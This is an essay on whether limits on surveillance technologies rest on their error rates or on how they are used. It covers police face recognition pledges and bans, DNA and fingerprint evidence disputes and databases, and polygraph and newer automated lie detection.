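IBM acted first, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software. IBM (2020) gave mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of basic human rights as its reasons. Krishna also asked for bias testing of any AI that police use, but he didn't say that IBM would offer the software again if it passed.

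Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and hoped that Congress would pass rules in the meantime. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 the company extended the pause indefinitely. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension because it considered the threats from police use "identical" to those of a year earlier.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The company gave up little by this, as Smith said it wasn't supplying any American police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*).

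None of the three companies made its return depend on an error rate. Amazon and Microsoft are still waiting for a law. All three have kept to the wording of their announcements, or say they have, but that wording leaves gaps.

| Company | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General-purpose" face recognition | Face matching built for a particular client |
| Amazon | Face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations | Searches for missing people, and Rekognition's other features |
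| Microsoft | Face recognition for US state and local police, and live recognition on mobile cameras for any police force in the world | Apparently, searches of stored images by some other agencies, if Microsoft approves the customer |

The gap between pledge and later conduct is widest at IBM. Three years after its 2020 letter, the company signed a contract with Britain's Home Office to develop a national biometrics database (Wilding, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). One phase of the work includes face matching for law enforcement. According to TechSpot, an IBM spokesperson said this was consistent with the 2020 commitment because the system can't take in video and isn't used for mass surveillance. That is a fair reading of the letter, but many people who read it in 2020 would have been surprised that it left room for a police face matching system.

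Amazon's moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud computing arm, in May 2026. The terms also set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. These include having a trained person examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match. The terms define law enforcement agencies more broadly than police departments, so Amazon may allow other investigators to use the technology. When the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon said that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach, according to Computer Weekly. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon denies it, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

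Microsoft has gone further than it promised. It says it has prohibited American police departments, and anyone acting for them, from using its face recognition services since the day of Smith's announcement. In 2024 it added the worldwide rule on mobile cameras, and it has turned down a California police department that wanted live recognition on body and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update. Microsoft tightened its limits while the software was improving, which is hard to explain if errors were its main concern.

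### Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia reversed itself within about a year. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021), enacted that April, barred local police from buying or using face recognition unless a state law expressly authorised it. In 2022 the legislature authorised it. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that several lawmakers said they had always seen the ban as temporary, to give them time to evaluate the technology. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who sponsored the new bill, said it would help police solve and prosecute crimes more efficiently. He cited the previous year's "shopping cart killer" murder investigation when he spoke to FFXnow (2022).

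The reasons Surovell gave reporters were about crime, but the bill also set accuracy conditions. Under Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022), police could use only algorithms that had scored at least 98% true positives in a NIST test and performed with minimal differences across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The ACLU of Virginia (2022) had objected that laboratory scores don't show how the software performs on real police databases, and that face recognition is "inherently authoritarian". The legislature responded to the first objection by requiring a test score, and to part of the second by forbidding police to use the software for surveillance or monitoring.

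The 98% rule shows how quickly a standard of this kind can stop restraining anyone. It allows an algorithm to miss one in 50 of the people on file, but by 2025 the best algorithm in NIST's mugshot test missed only about one in 2,000. The rule also limits only missed matches, not the false matches that lead to wrongful arrests. The clause on differences between groups might exclude software that makes false matches more often for Black people, but it doesn't limit false matches that are equally common across groups.

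Lifting the ban made little difference at first. Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), a report the state was required to produce, found that no department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. In a survey, 151 of 154 departments said they hadn't used it. Two of the other three had withheld their reports to protect investigations, and one didn't know it had to file any. The most common reason for never having considered the technology was lack of money, which 67 departments gave, while 57 had never thought about it. Difficulty complying with the state's rules accounted for only eight of the 202 answers. Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the 2022 act among the laws expiring in 2026.

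New Orleans also relaxed a ban in 2022, at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell. The police had been using face recognition for years despite the ban, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The new ordinance allowed searches only for certain violent crimes, and trained examiners at a state facility had to oversee them. The city had one of the highest murder rates in the country that year, which probably mattered more to the council than any improvement in the software.

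Police then got around the new rules as well. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police officer, runs a network of cameras on private property. For two years it compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent matches to officers through an app, even though city policy forbade automated face recognition for surveillance, as French (2025) reports. The safeguards in the 2022 ordinance covered searches by police, but not searches that a private group ran for them. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 amid questions about whether they were legal, then asked the council to loosen the rules. She told councillors that the police had seen the benefit of an immediate alert, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Supporters credit the cameras with helping to cut crime.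 The council postponed its decision in September 2025.

Kirkpatrick doesn't mention error rates, but the argument depends on them, because nobody would ask a council for alerts that were usually wrong. More accurate software is more useful to police and harder to give up, so it can weaken a ban even if nobody cites accuracy.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some kinds of face recognition based mainly on their use and sets accuracy rules for other kinds.

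Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, as they pass, and live face recognition is the main example. Police may still use it in three situations, and only where it is strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
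- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start and then apply within 24 hours. London's deployments at crime hotspots, with thousands of names on the watchlist, would be very hard to fit into these exceptions.

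The Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, cover both kinds of objection. Recital 32 describes live identification as particularly intrusive because it can affect the private lives of much of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from protesting. It adds that technical inaccuracies can produce biased results, and that police working in real time have little chance to check them. Perfect software would remove the second set of reasons and leave the first. The ban would still apply, because nothing in Article 5 exempts a system for being accurate. (The same article bans emotion recognition at work and in schools.)

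The ban doesn't cover searches of stored images. The Act treats them as high-risk, so developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, and in most cases two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Developers can satisfy the accuracy rule by building better software. If Moscow's police had been subject to the Act, Article 5 would have forbidden them to identify Nikolay Glukhin with live cameras on the underground, since his protest was not one of the listed crimes. Article 5 would not have stopped them from running his Telegram pictures through a database, though the rules on high-risk systems would have applied.

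The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. It is too early to tell whether the ban will last.

### Do rules about use last longer?

The American cases loosely fit the idea that restrictions last longer when they are justified by how face recognition is used rather than by its errors. San Francisco based its ban on concerns about use, and the ban was still in place in 2024, when reporters found police getting around it. Microsoft asked for a law grounded in human rights and has since tightened its limits. Virginia's legislators wanted time to evaluate the technology, and they relaxed their ban once they felt they had done so. But Boston's ban rested partly on errors and seems to have lasted just as well, while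 IBM raised some of the strongest concerns about use and was working on face matching for the British government three years later.

Another explanation, that limits last when nobody has to give anything up, fits about as well. Boston's police said they weren't using face recognition when the council banned it, and Microsoft had no American police customers to lose. New Orleans police had been using face recognition for years and wanted to keep using it. Amazon is an exception, since it had police customers and has kept its moratorium. Party politics explains less than one might expect, because Democrats led the change in both Virginia and New Orleans.

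These seven American cases are too few and too unrepresentative to separate the explanations, since they are the well-known ones. The stated reasons are also weak evidence. Peskin's remark shows that a sponsor's own reasons can differ from those in the law, and councillors who vote the same way may have different worries.

San Francisco's finding is also less secure than it looks, because the supervisors said only that the harms of face recognition outweighed its "purported" benefits. If accurate software helps police find more murderers, a later board could accept everything the finding says about surveillance and still decide that the benefits outweigh the harms.

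## How did disputes over DNA and fingerprints move from reliability to databases?

Lawyers have argued about DNA evidence since the late 1980s, roughly thirty years longer than about police face recognition. For most of the first decade, they argued about whether juries could believe a match. By 2008, the biggest cases were about whose DNA the police could keep, and hardly anyone involved doubted that the tests worked.

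### People v. Castro

In February 1987, someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police arrested Joseph Castro, who said the apparent blood on his watch was his own. A private laboratory, Lifecodes, compared DNA from the blood with Ponce's and declared a match. Its scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

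Defence lawyers rarely challenged DNA evidence at the time, partly because of the cost (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2017), but Castro's lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, did. After a 12-week hearing in *People v. Castro* (1989), Judge Gerald Sheindlin asked whether the theory was sound, whether reliable techniques existed, and whether Lifecodes had used them properly. All the experts accepted the theory that people's DNA differs at many sites, so testing enough of them can identify one person. Sheindlin accepted the techniques too. The laboratory cut the DNA into fragments, sorted them by length in a gel and photographed them as a row of bands. Two samples matched if their bands lined up.

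Lifecodes had used these techniques badly. At one site, the blood on the watch showed five bands and Ponce's showed three. If the extra two were human, the blood could not have been hers. Lifecodes attributed them to bacteria, but its own tests for bacterial DNA did not detect them, and it never repeated the original test. It also judged the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without running both a male and a female sample for comparison. By the end, both sides accepted that the jury could not hear about the match.

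Sheindlin did allow the prosecution to show that the blood was not Castro's. The bands in Castro's sample were plainly in different places, and ruling someone out requires no statistics. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, so Lifecodes had been right about the match but had lacked the evidence to prove it.

The geneticist Eric Lander, a defence witness, wrote in 1989 that laboratories had to meet higher standards to diagnose strep throat than to put a defendant on death row (quoted in BioWorld, 1994). Better controls could address that objection, and forensic laboratories gradually adopted them.

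### The argument about the odds

Scientists also disagreed about how rare a matching profile was. At each site a person has two versions of the DNA, one from each parent. If the two versions make up shares *p* and *q* of all the copies in a population, and people choose partners without regard to them, the share of people with that pair is 2*pq*. Multiplying across sites gives the frequency of the whole profile:

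*frequency = 2p₁q₁ × 2p₂q₂ × 2p₃q₃ × …*

If a DNA profile's two versions at each of four sites have frequencies of 10% and 5%, 1% of people match it at each site and one person in 100 million matches it at all four.

In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that people often marry within their own ethnic group, so a genetic variant that is rare nationally may be common in the defendant's community. The Harvard Crimson (1994) explained that they disputed the statistics rather than the laboratory technique. Their objection mattered a great deal for profiles with few DNA sites but hardly at all for profiles with many.

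| Sites tested | Both versions as common as in the whole population | Both versions twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 390,000 |
| 16 | 1 in 10³² | 1 in 2 × 10²² |

In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a compromise. Experts would calculate the probability of a chance match using each genetic variant's highest frequency in any of several populations, or 5% if that was higher. Many statisticians thought this too cautious. Roeder (1994), in *DNA Fingerprinting*, argued that people vary so much genetically that small faults in the model rarely matter.

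Lander had sat on that committee. In October 1994 he and Bruce Budowle, an FBI scientist who had been his opponent, announced in *Nature* that the dispute "has been laid to rest". Balding and Donnelly, in *How convincing is DNA evidence?*, agreed that scientists had resolved some of the controversy but thought courts still had a misleading picture of the evidence's strength. In 1996 a second committee dropped the 1992 compromise and recommended a smaller correction.

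Later tests used more DNA sites, so the argument about ethnic groups stopped making a difference in practice, without either side having to win it. A British profile now covers 16 sites and a sex marker, according to *Supplementary content* from the FIND Strategy Board, which oversees the country's DNA and fingerprint databases. Experts usually tell British courts that the chance of a coincidental match between unrelated people is one in a billion, a deliberately cautious figure.

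Comparing more DNA sites does not help if a laboratory tests the wrong person's DNA. In 2011 British police charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester after a laboratory reused a plastic tray that had held his DNA. He spent months in custody.

### Whose DNA do the police keep?

Disputes about databases concern whose records a search covers, how long police keep them and for what purposes police may search them. Congress authorised a national DNA database in 1994, while scientists were still arguing about the odds of a chance match, and Britain opened its own in 1995.

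| Database | Earlier size | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| United States, offender profiles | 441,181 (December 2000) | Over 26.5 million (2026), probably including people arrested but not convicted |
| United Kingdom, people | 3.8 million (March 2007) | About 6.15 million (March 2025) |

The American figures come from Pryor, Ranka and colleagues (2025), in *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*, and from ISHI's *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (2026), which announces a talk by the FBI official who runs the database. The British figures come from ITPro's *UK DNA database biggest in world* and the FIND Strategy Board's *Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board Annual Report* (2025).

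Until 2013 police in England and Wales could indefinitely keep the DNA of anyone they arrested for all but the most trivial offences. Two people from Sheffield challenged this. A court had acquitted S, an 11-year-old boy, of attempted robbery, and prosecutors had dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper. In *Grand Chamber Judgment S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that the police had violated their right to private life. The judges objected that the power was "blanket and indiscriminate" because it took no account of a suspect's age or the seriousness of the offence. Nobody disputed a test result, so more accurate testing could not have met the judges' objection.

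Parliament changed the rules with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police may keep the profiles of convicted adults indefinitely. For someone charged with a serious offence but not convicted, the limit is three years, or five if a judge agrees. Police must delete the profile of someone arrested for a minor offence and not convicted, unless that person has an earlier conviction. With narrow exceptions, they must also destroy the physical sample, which contains the person's whole genome, within six months.

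This rule about use has lasted more than a decade, but it restricts how long police keep DNA profiles more than it restricts searches. Police still search every arrested person's profile against unsolved crimes before deleting it. The database also keeps growing, with 335,933 profiles added and 157,392 deleted in 2024–25.

### Maryland v. King

In 2013 the US Supreme Court, by contrast, upheld the swabbing of an arrested man for DNA by five votes to four. Police in Maryland had arrested Alonzo King in 2009 for threatening people with a shotgun and swabbed his cheek. Almost four months later his profile matched DNA from a 2003 rape, and a court convicted him of the rape.

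Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, compared the swab to fingerprinting or photographing a suspect at the police station. He called the usefulness of DNA identification "already undisputed", according to the text in Oxford University Press' *Maryland v. King*. The majority was also reassured by the limits in Maryland's law, which required the state to destroy samples from people it did not convict and allowed their use only for identification, as the Federalist Society's *Maryland v. King* explains. The defence had attacked accuracy in *Castro*, but it was now part of the government's case, because an unreliable test would have been a poor way to establish whom the police were holding.

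Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, said that the police already knew who King was because they had his full name, date of birth and address, as The New York Times reported. He thought the real purpose of the swab was to solve old crimes by searching people whom nobody suspected of them. When Maryland's lawyer cited 42 convictions from such swabs at the hearing, Scalia replied that unreasonable searches would produce more convictions too. "That proves absolutely nothing," he said (quoted in Murphy, 2013). He added that fingerprinting had spread from convicts to arrested people, then to civil servants, immigrants and, in some states, everyone with a driving licence. The Cato Institute, which shared his fear of a "genetic panopticon", thought DNA was on a similar path.

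### DNA from migrants

Since 2020 the US government has taken DNA from large numbers of people it accuses of no crime. That year the Justice Department removed an exemption that had let immigration agencies avoid taking DNA from most detainees. The detainee section of the FBI's DNA database grew from 23,212 profiles in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to updated figures from Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024). That is more than 17% of the profiles that police compare with crime scene DNA, and the share could pass a third by 2030 if profiles are added at the 2025 rate.

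Georgetown's researchers estimate that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) submitted almost 920,000 of these profiles in 2025. ICE doesn't publish its own figure, so they subtracted the border agency's known share from the total. According to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*, the border agency also sent the FBI the profiles of 492 children under 14 in about a year, including one four-year-old, although the agency's own minimum age is 14. The FBI keeps the physical samples as well as the profiles, which British police may not do.

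In March 2025 an ICE lawyer wrote that the "primary purpose" of the power was to build a national DNA database for solving crimes. This statement is close to what Scalia said about Maryland's law, and it weakens any defence of the programme that relies on *King*. Kennedy's reasoning concerned people arrested for serious crimes, and many immigration detainees face no criminal charge.

The collection has also reached people who are not migrants. Reason (2025) reports that the border agency sent in the DNA of about 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024, and Georgetown Law's *Raiding the U.S. Citizen Genome* (2025) found no principle behind agents' decisions about whom to swab. Dingell and Raskin (2026), two members of Congress, complained to ministers that a Canadian retiree with no known criminal record had to give a sample at a Michigan bridge crossing. Ronald Genao-Díaz refused to give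 a sample, and the government prosecuted him although agents had already verified his fingerprints, passport and national identity card (Mohamed, *He Was Leaving the U.S. CBP Demanded His DNA Anyway*, 2026). Four people whom agents detained at protests outside an ICE building near Chicago are suing over their samples, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case (CBS News, *Chicago DNA lawsuit used as case study in new "genetic surveillance" report*, 2026).

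None of these complaints is about a false match. National figures offer little support for the government's best reply, which is that more profiles solve more crimes. In early 2024 the database had helped about 680,000 investigations and held about 1.3 million crime scene profiles, a ratio of 52%. By 2026 it held profiles of some 4.5 million more people, and the ratio was still 52%. The ratio is a crude measure, and a profile added last year may match a crime next year.

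### Searching for relatives

Police can sometimes use a DNA database to find a person whose profile is not in it. Parents, children and siblings share much of a DNA profile, so when a crime scene profile matches nobody, police can look for partial matches that might be relatives. British police ran only 39 of these familial searches in 2024–25, each with the approval of the FIND Strategy Board's chair or a deputy. Maryland bans familial searches of its own database.

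Genealogy websites can detect much more distant relatives, including third cousins, because they compare hundreds of thousands of DNA sites instead of 16 or 20. In 2018 investigators in California uploaded a profile from the Golden State Killer's crimes to GEDmatch, a public site where people look for relatives. They found distant cousins and traced the family trees back to common ancestors. Then they worked forward through the descendants, looking for a man of the right age who had lived in the right places. That led them to Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer. DNA from his rubbish matched the profile directly, and he later pleaded guilty to 13 murders.

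In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a search of 1.28 million people's DNA would find a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent, and that a database covering about 2% of that population would find one for almost all of them. The limits that followed *Marper* offer little protection because they govern whose profiles the police keep, and a cousin's DNA can identify someone who never gave a sample. In 2019, GEDmatch restricted police searches to users who had agreed to them. Later that year, a Florida detective revealed that a judge had let him search the whole database.

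Searching DNA databases for a culprit's relatives also creates a new kind of mistake. In 2014 police in Idaho Falls investigated Michael Usry, a New Orleans film-maker, for a 1996 murder because his father's DNA in a genealogy database closely resembled the killer's. A test of his own DNA cleared him. In 2019 genealogists working on the same murder led police to Brian Dripps, who confessed, and a court cleared Christopher Tapp, who had spent twenty years in prison for it.

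### How wider searches bring error back

John Puckett's case shows how searching a large database can make a fairly strong DNA match weak evidence. In 1972 someone sexually assaulted and killed Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in San Francisco. When police tested the DNA decades later, it had decayed, and the laboratory could read fewer than half the usual sites. A search of about 338,000 people in California's database matched Puckett, who had earlier convictions for sexual assault. The prosecution told the jury that about one person in 1.1 million would share the profile.

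If the killer was not in the database, the expected number of coincidental matches was 338,000 divided by 1.1 million, or 0.31. The chance of at least one was about 26%. The 1996 committee had recommended multiplying the match probability by the database's size, but the judge did not let the jurors hear the result, and they convicted Puckett in 2008. With today's databases, the same calculation gives far more coincidental matches.

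| Database | People or profiles | Expected coincidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| California, when police found Puckett | 338,000 | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 6.15 million | 5.6 |
| United States, 2026 | 26.5 million | 24 |

The figure of 0.31 is not the probability that Puckett was innocent. Statisticians including Peter Donnelly have argued that a database search does not weaken the evidence against the person it finds, because it also rules out everyone else on the list. The strength of the case depends on how many people outside the list could have committed the crime. Suppose there were 1.1 million such men, each as likely a suspect as Puckett before the search. About one of them would share the profile by chance, so the DNA alone would leave a roughly even chance that it was Puckett's. His record made him a more likely suspect than a stranger, but police had no other strong evidence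 that he had been in Sylvester's flat. Their case would have been much stronger if they had suspected him before finding the match.

A full profile from a clean sample will hardly ever match an innocent person by chance. But British rules let police load a crime scene profile with as few as four sites onto the database. If one person in 100,000 shares that partial profile, a search of the whole UK database will return about 60 innocent people. Police can then use age and location to narrow the list, as they do after a familial search.

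Mixtures of several people's DNA are harder still. One person contributes at most two numbers at each site. If police find 12, 14, 15 and 19, at least two people left DNA there, and anyone with one of the ten possible pairs of those numbers fits. If each number has a 10% share of the population, a stranger has a 16% chance of fitting the site, compared with 2% if one person had left only 14 and 19. With three people and six numbers at every site, the chance is 36% a site, or about one in 13 million over 16 sites, and a search of 26.5 million profiles would return about two people by coincidence.

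Analysts therefore also use the strength of the signal for each number, since a person who left more DNA produces stronger signals. In 2013 NIST sent 108 laboratories the same invented mixture of four people's DNA, made to look like a mixture of two. Seventy-four of them wrongly included a person who had contributed nothing. Many laboratories have since moved to software that estimates how much more likely the signal is if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The software is an improvement, but two programs can disagree. In a 2016 New York murder case, one program strongly supported the theory that Oral Hillary had contributed to a sample and another did not. The judge excluded the result against him, and he was acquitted.

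More sensitive DNA tests create another risk. In 2012 police in California charged Lukis Anderson with murder because his DNA was under the victim's fingernails. He had been drunk in hospital that night, and the paramedics who took him there had later attended the victim. The test correctly identified his DNA, so a more accurate one would have given the same result.

### Fingerprints went the other way round

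British courts have accepted fingerprints since 1902, and the Illinois Supreme Court accepted them in 1911. Police built files of millions of people's prints, but nobody properly measured how often examiners made mistakes. An examiner compares the pattern of the ridges, then details such as where they end or fork, and judges whether two prints came from one person. A second examiner checks the decision. The FIND Strategy Board describes the decision as subjective and says that nobody can prove each person's prints are unique.

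After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a match to a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. The computer returned 20 candidates, and three FBI examiners matched the print to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A court-appointed defence expert agreed. Spanish police had doubts from the start, and in May they matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. By then Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. The US government apologised and paid him $2 million. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually alike, and that searching such a large database could turn up an innocent person with a print that similar.

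In 2009 a National Research Council committee concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence reliably to one person. In a large test for the FBI, published in 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints. Examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in six of roughly 4,000 comparisons and missed 7.5% of the true matches. Many of the mismatched pairs were lookalikes found by searching the FBI's files, which made the test hard, though the examiners knew they were being tested.

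At that rate, an examiner who checked 20 lookalikes from a search like Mayfield's would make a false match about 3% of the time. A second examiner working independently would have caught all six errors in the study, but in Mayfield's case the later examiners knew what the first had decided. President Obama's science advisers reviewed the evidence in 2016 and judged the method valid but said it produced more false matches than many jurors would expect. They said the rate could be as high as one in 306 based on the FBI's data and one in 18 based on a study from Miami.

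### Do reliability disputes end or come back?

The debate over DNA comes closest to shifting from error to use. Few people have reopened the old dispute about how reliably a clean sample from one person can be compared with one suspect, and objections to keeping and searching DNA have since grown. Fingerprints don't fit this pattern, because governments had built enormous files and used them on immigrants and civil servants decades before anyone published a serious error rate.

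With both DNA and fingerprints, people stayed as confident in the method when they put it to harder uses. Puckett's jury heard a DNA match figure suited to a suspect whom police had found by other means, although police had found Puckett through a database search. The FBI told a court it was 100% certain that a partial fingerprint was Mayfield's, after a search of millions of prints.

This supports a different reading, in which each new technique starts its own reliability dispute while the argument about databases continues. The dates fit this reading better than a sequence of stages. Britain opened its database a year before the second American committee reported on match statistics. The Supreme Court called the usefulness of DNA identification undisputed in 2013, the year most laboratories failed NIST's mixture test. Kennedy was right about a swab from one man's cheek, and a defendant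 in King's position had little to gain from challenging the test, but a defendant whom police had linked to a mixture of four people's DNA still had a great deal to gain.

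## Would lie detection or mind reading be acceptable if it were accurate?

Lie detection is older than DNA testing but has never become reliable, so lawmakers and judges have seldom had to decide whether they would accept an accurate lie detector. Some of their rules exist because lie detectors make mistakes, while others would apply equally to one that made none.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. In the usual test, an examiner mixes questions about the matter under investigation with comparison questions that make almost anyone uneasy, such as whether the person has ever lied to someone who trusted them. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the first kind and an innocent person to the second. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying, so an innocent employee may sweat when asked about the investigation because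 she fears losing her career, while a practised liar may stay calm.

The US Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned the National Research Council to review the evidence on polygraphs. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The polygraph therefore does detect something, but few of the studies resembled the screening of government employees, and the Council called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak".

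In the committee's best-known argument, a hypothetical agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, with a polygraph whose accuracy index is 0.90. If the examiners set it to catch 8 of the spies, it also flags about 1,600 innocent people. If they set it to flag only about 40 innocent people, it catches 2 of the spies.

The Energy Department responded by testing fewer people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's screening programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07. The department kept the polygraph for the most sensitive jobs, although the test is no more accurate for the people who hold them.

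### What the law objects to

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest that a worker or job applicant take a lie detector test. Complaints about the polygraph's errors helped to pass the law, but its definition of a lie detector doesn't mention errors. It covers devices whose results are used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual", so the ban would probably cover a perfectly accurate brain scanner as clearly as it covers an inaccurate polygraph.

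The exemptions also have little to do with accuracy. The U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* exempts government employers, national security contractors, security firms, companies that handle drugs, and some investigations of particular incidents. A polygraph works no better on a government clerk than on a bank clerk, so Congress must have thought that only some purposes justified the test.

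In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court relied mainly on doubts about whether polygraphs were reliable. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as a drug informant for the Air Force, failed a urine test for methamphetamine. A polygraph examiner saw no sign of deception when he denied using drugs, but a military rule kept all polygraph evidence out of trials. Eight of the nine justices upheld the rule. A majority reasoned that the military could reasonably exclude polygraphs because experts disagreed about whether they worked.

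Justice Clarence Thomas gave a further reason, that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job and jurors might defer to a machine. That objection would apply even to a perfect polygraph, but only three other justices joined him on it. The other four who upheld the rule doubted that a total ban was wise. They also pointed out that the government was calling polygraphs unreliable in court while relying on them for security decisions. The exclusion rule would therefore have much weaker support if lie detectors were accurate. Scheffer, the defendant, wanted the jury to hear his result, so a rule that kept out accurate evidence would have hurt him.

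### A lie detector that is right 99.9% of the time

If a new test caught 99.9% of liars and cleared 99.9% of truth-tellers, it would flag almost all of the 10 spies among the same 10,000 employees, along with about 10 of the 9,990 others.

| | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | About 1,600 | 200 |
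| Polygraph set to spare the innocent | 2 | About 40 | 20 |
| Test that is 99.9% accurate on both measures | 10 | About 10 | 1 |

Half of the people who fail are still innocent, because spies are so rare. An agency that dismissed all 20 would wrong ten people, so the reliability objection still partly applies. If the errors were random, a second test would clear nearly all ten. But if the test misreads a lasting trait, such as an unusual reaction to stress, the same ten could fail every time, just as a few volunteers with lookalikes on the list kept setting off police cameras in the National Physical Laboratory's trial.

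Even if lie detection or mind reading were accurate, the objections unrelated to error would remain. An employer who could find out whether a worker is a spy could also find out whether she plans to join a union, is looking for another job or dislikes her manager. A government could ask officials which of them had spoken to a journalist. Today people can often protect themselves from such questions by lying. An accurate test would remove that protection, almost always to the benefit of those already in a position to ask.

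Requiring consent would protect suspects less than it seems to. If the test were known to be accurate, most innocent suspects would want to take it, so a refusal would look like a confession. Innocent people with other reasons to refuse, such as a suspect who was with a lover at the time of the crime, would face the same suspicion as the guilty. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to treat a defendant's silence at trial as a sign of guilt, and refusing an accurate test would need similar protection, both in court and outside it.

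A strong argument for allowing an accurate lie detector is that it could clear innocent people. Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match, could have used one to end her case in an afternoon. It could also help people whom police wrongly suspect for other reasons, and asylum seekers who are telling the truth but have no documents. Anyone who would ban the technology everywhere has to justify denying these people a way to prove their honesty. It seems more defensible to let accused people offer a result in their own favour while forbidding employers and police to demand one, though this rule would be hard to enforce because refusing a test could itself look like guilt.

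Even a perfect detector would reveal only whether a person believes what they say. A witness who sincerely picks the wrong man from a line-up would pass.

### Newer lie detectors

No available method comes close to 99.9% accuracy. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on software that looks for lies in written or transcribed statements. It estimated a pooled accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 models, compared with 50% for guessing. If that rate applied equally to liars and truth-tellers, the software would catch about 7 of the 10 spies and flag about 2,560 innocent people, which is worse than the polygraph.

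Better AI has hardly helped. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods once the researchers adjusted for other differences between studies. The models in the review are older than today's best, so newer ones may do somewhat better, but the same shortage of good examples will remain. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could check. Performance was lowest, at about 62%, in face-to-face and other offline experiments, which are probably the closest to a police interview.

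Face recognition developers had plenty of labelled photographs, but nobody has a large collection of real, high-stakes lies with reliable labels, because researchers usually don't know whether a speaker was lying.

Lie detection from video has the same problem in a more misleading form. *GenLie* (2026), which proposes a new detector, reports how older ones did on three collections of clips. On clips from real trials, five of them gave a lying speaker a higher score than a truthful one about 97% of the time or more. On the other two collections, the same five did so only 52% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. *GenLie* suggests that flaws in the recordings account for some of the success on the trial clips.

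Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to find which parts of the brain are active, seemed to offer a way to detect lies without relying on the body's ambiguous reactions. According to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, studies often claim accuracy of 90% or more, and at least two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, offered scans commercially. But the volunteers in these studies were willing and fairly relaxed, and in the typical experiment a researcher had told them when to lie. *fMRI and Lie Detection* raises the question of whether a person who follows an instruction to lie is really lying.

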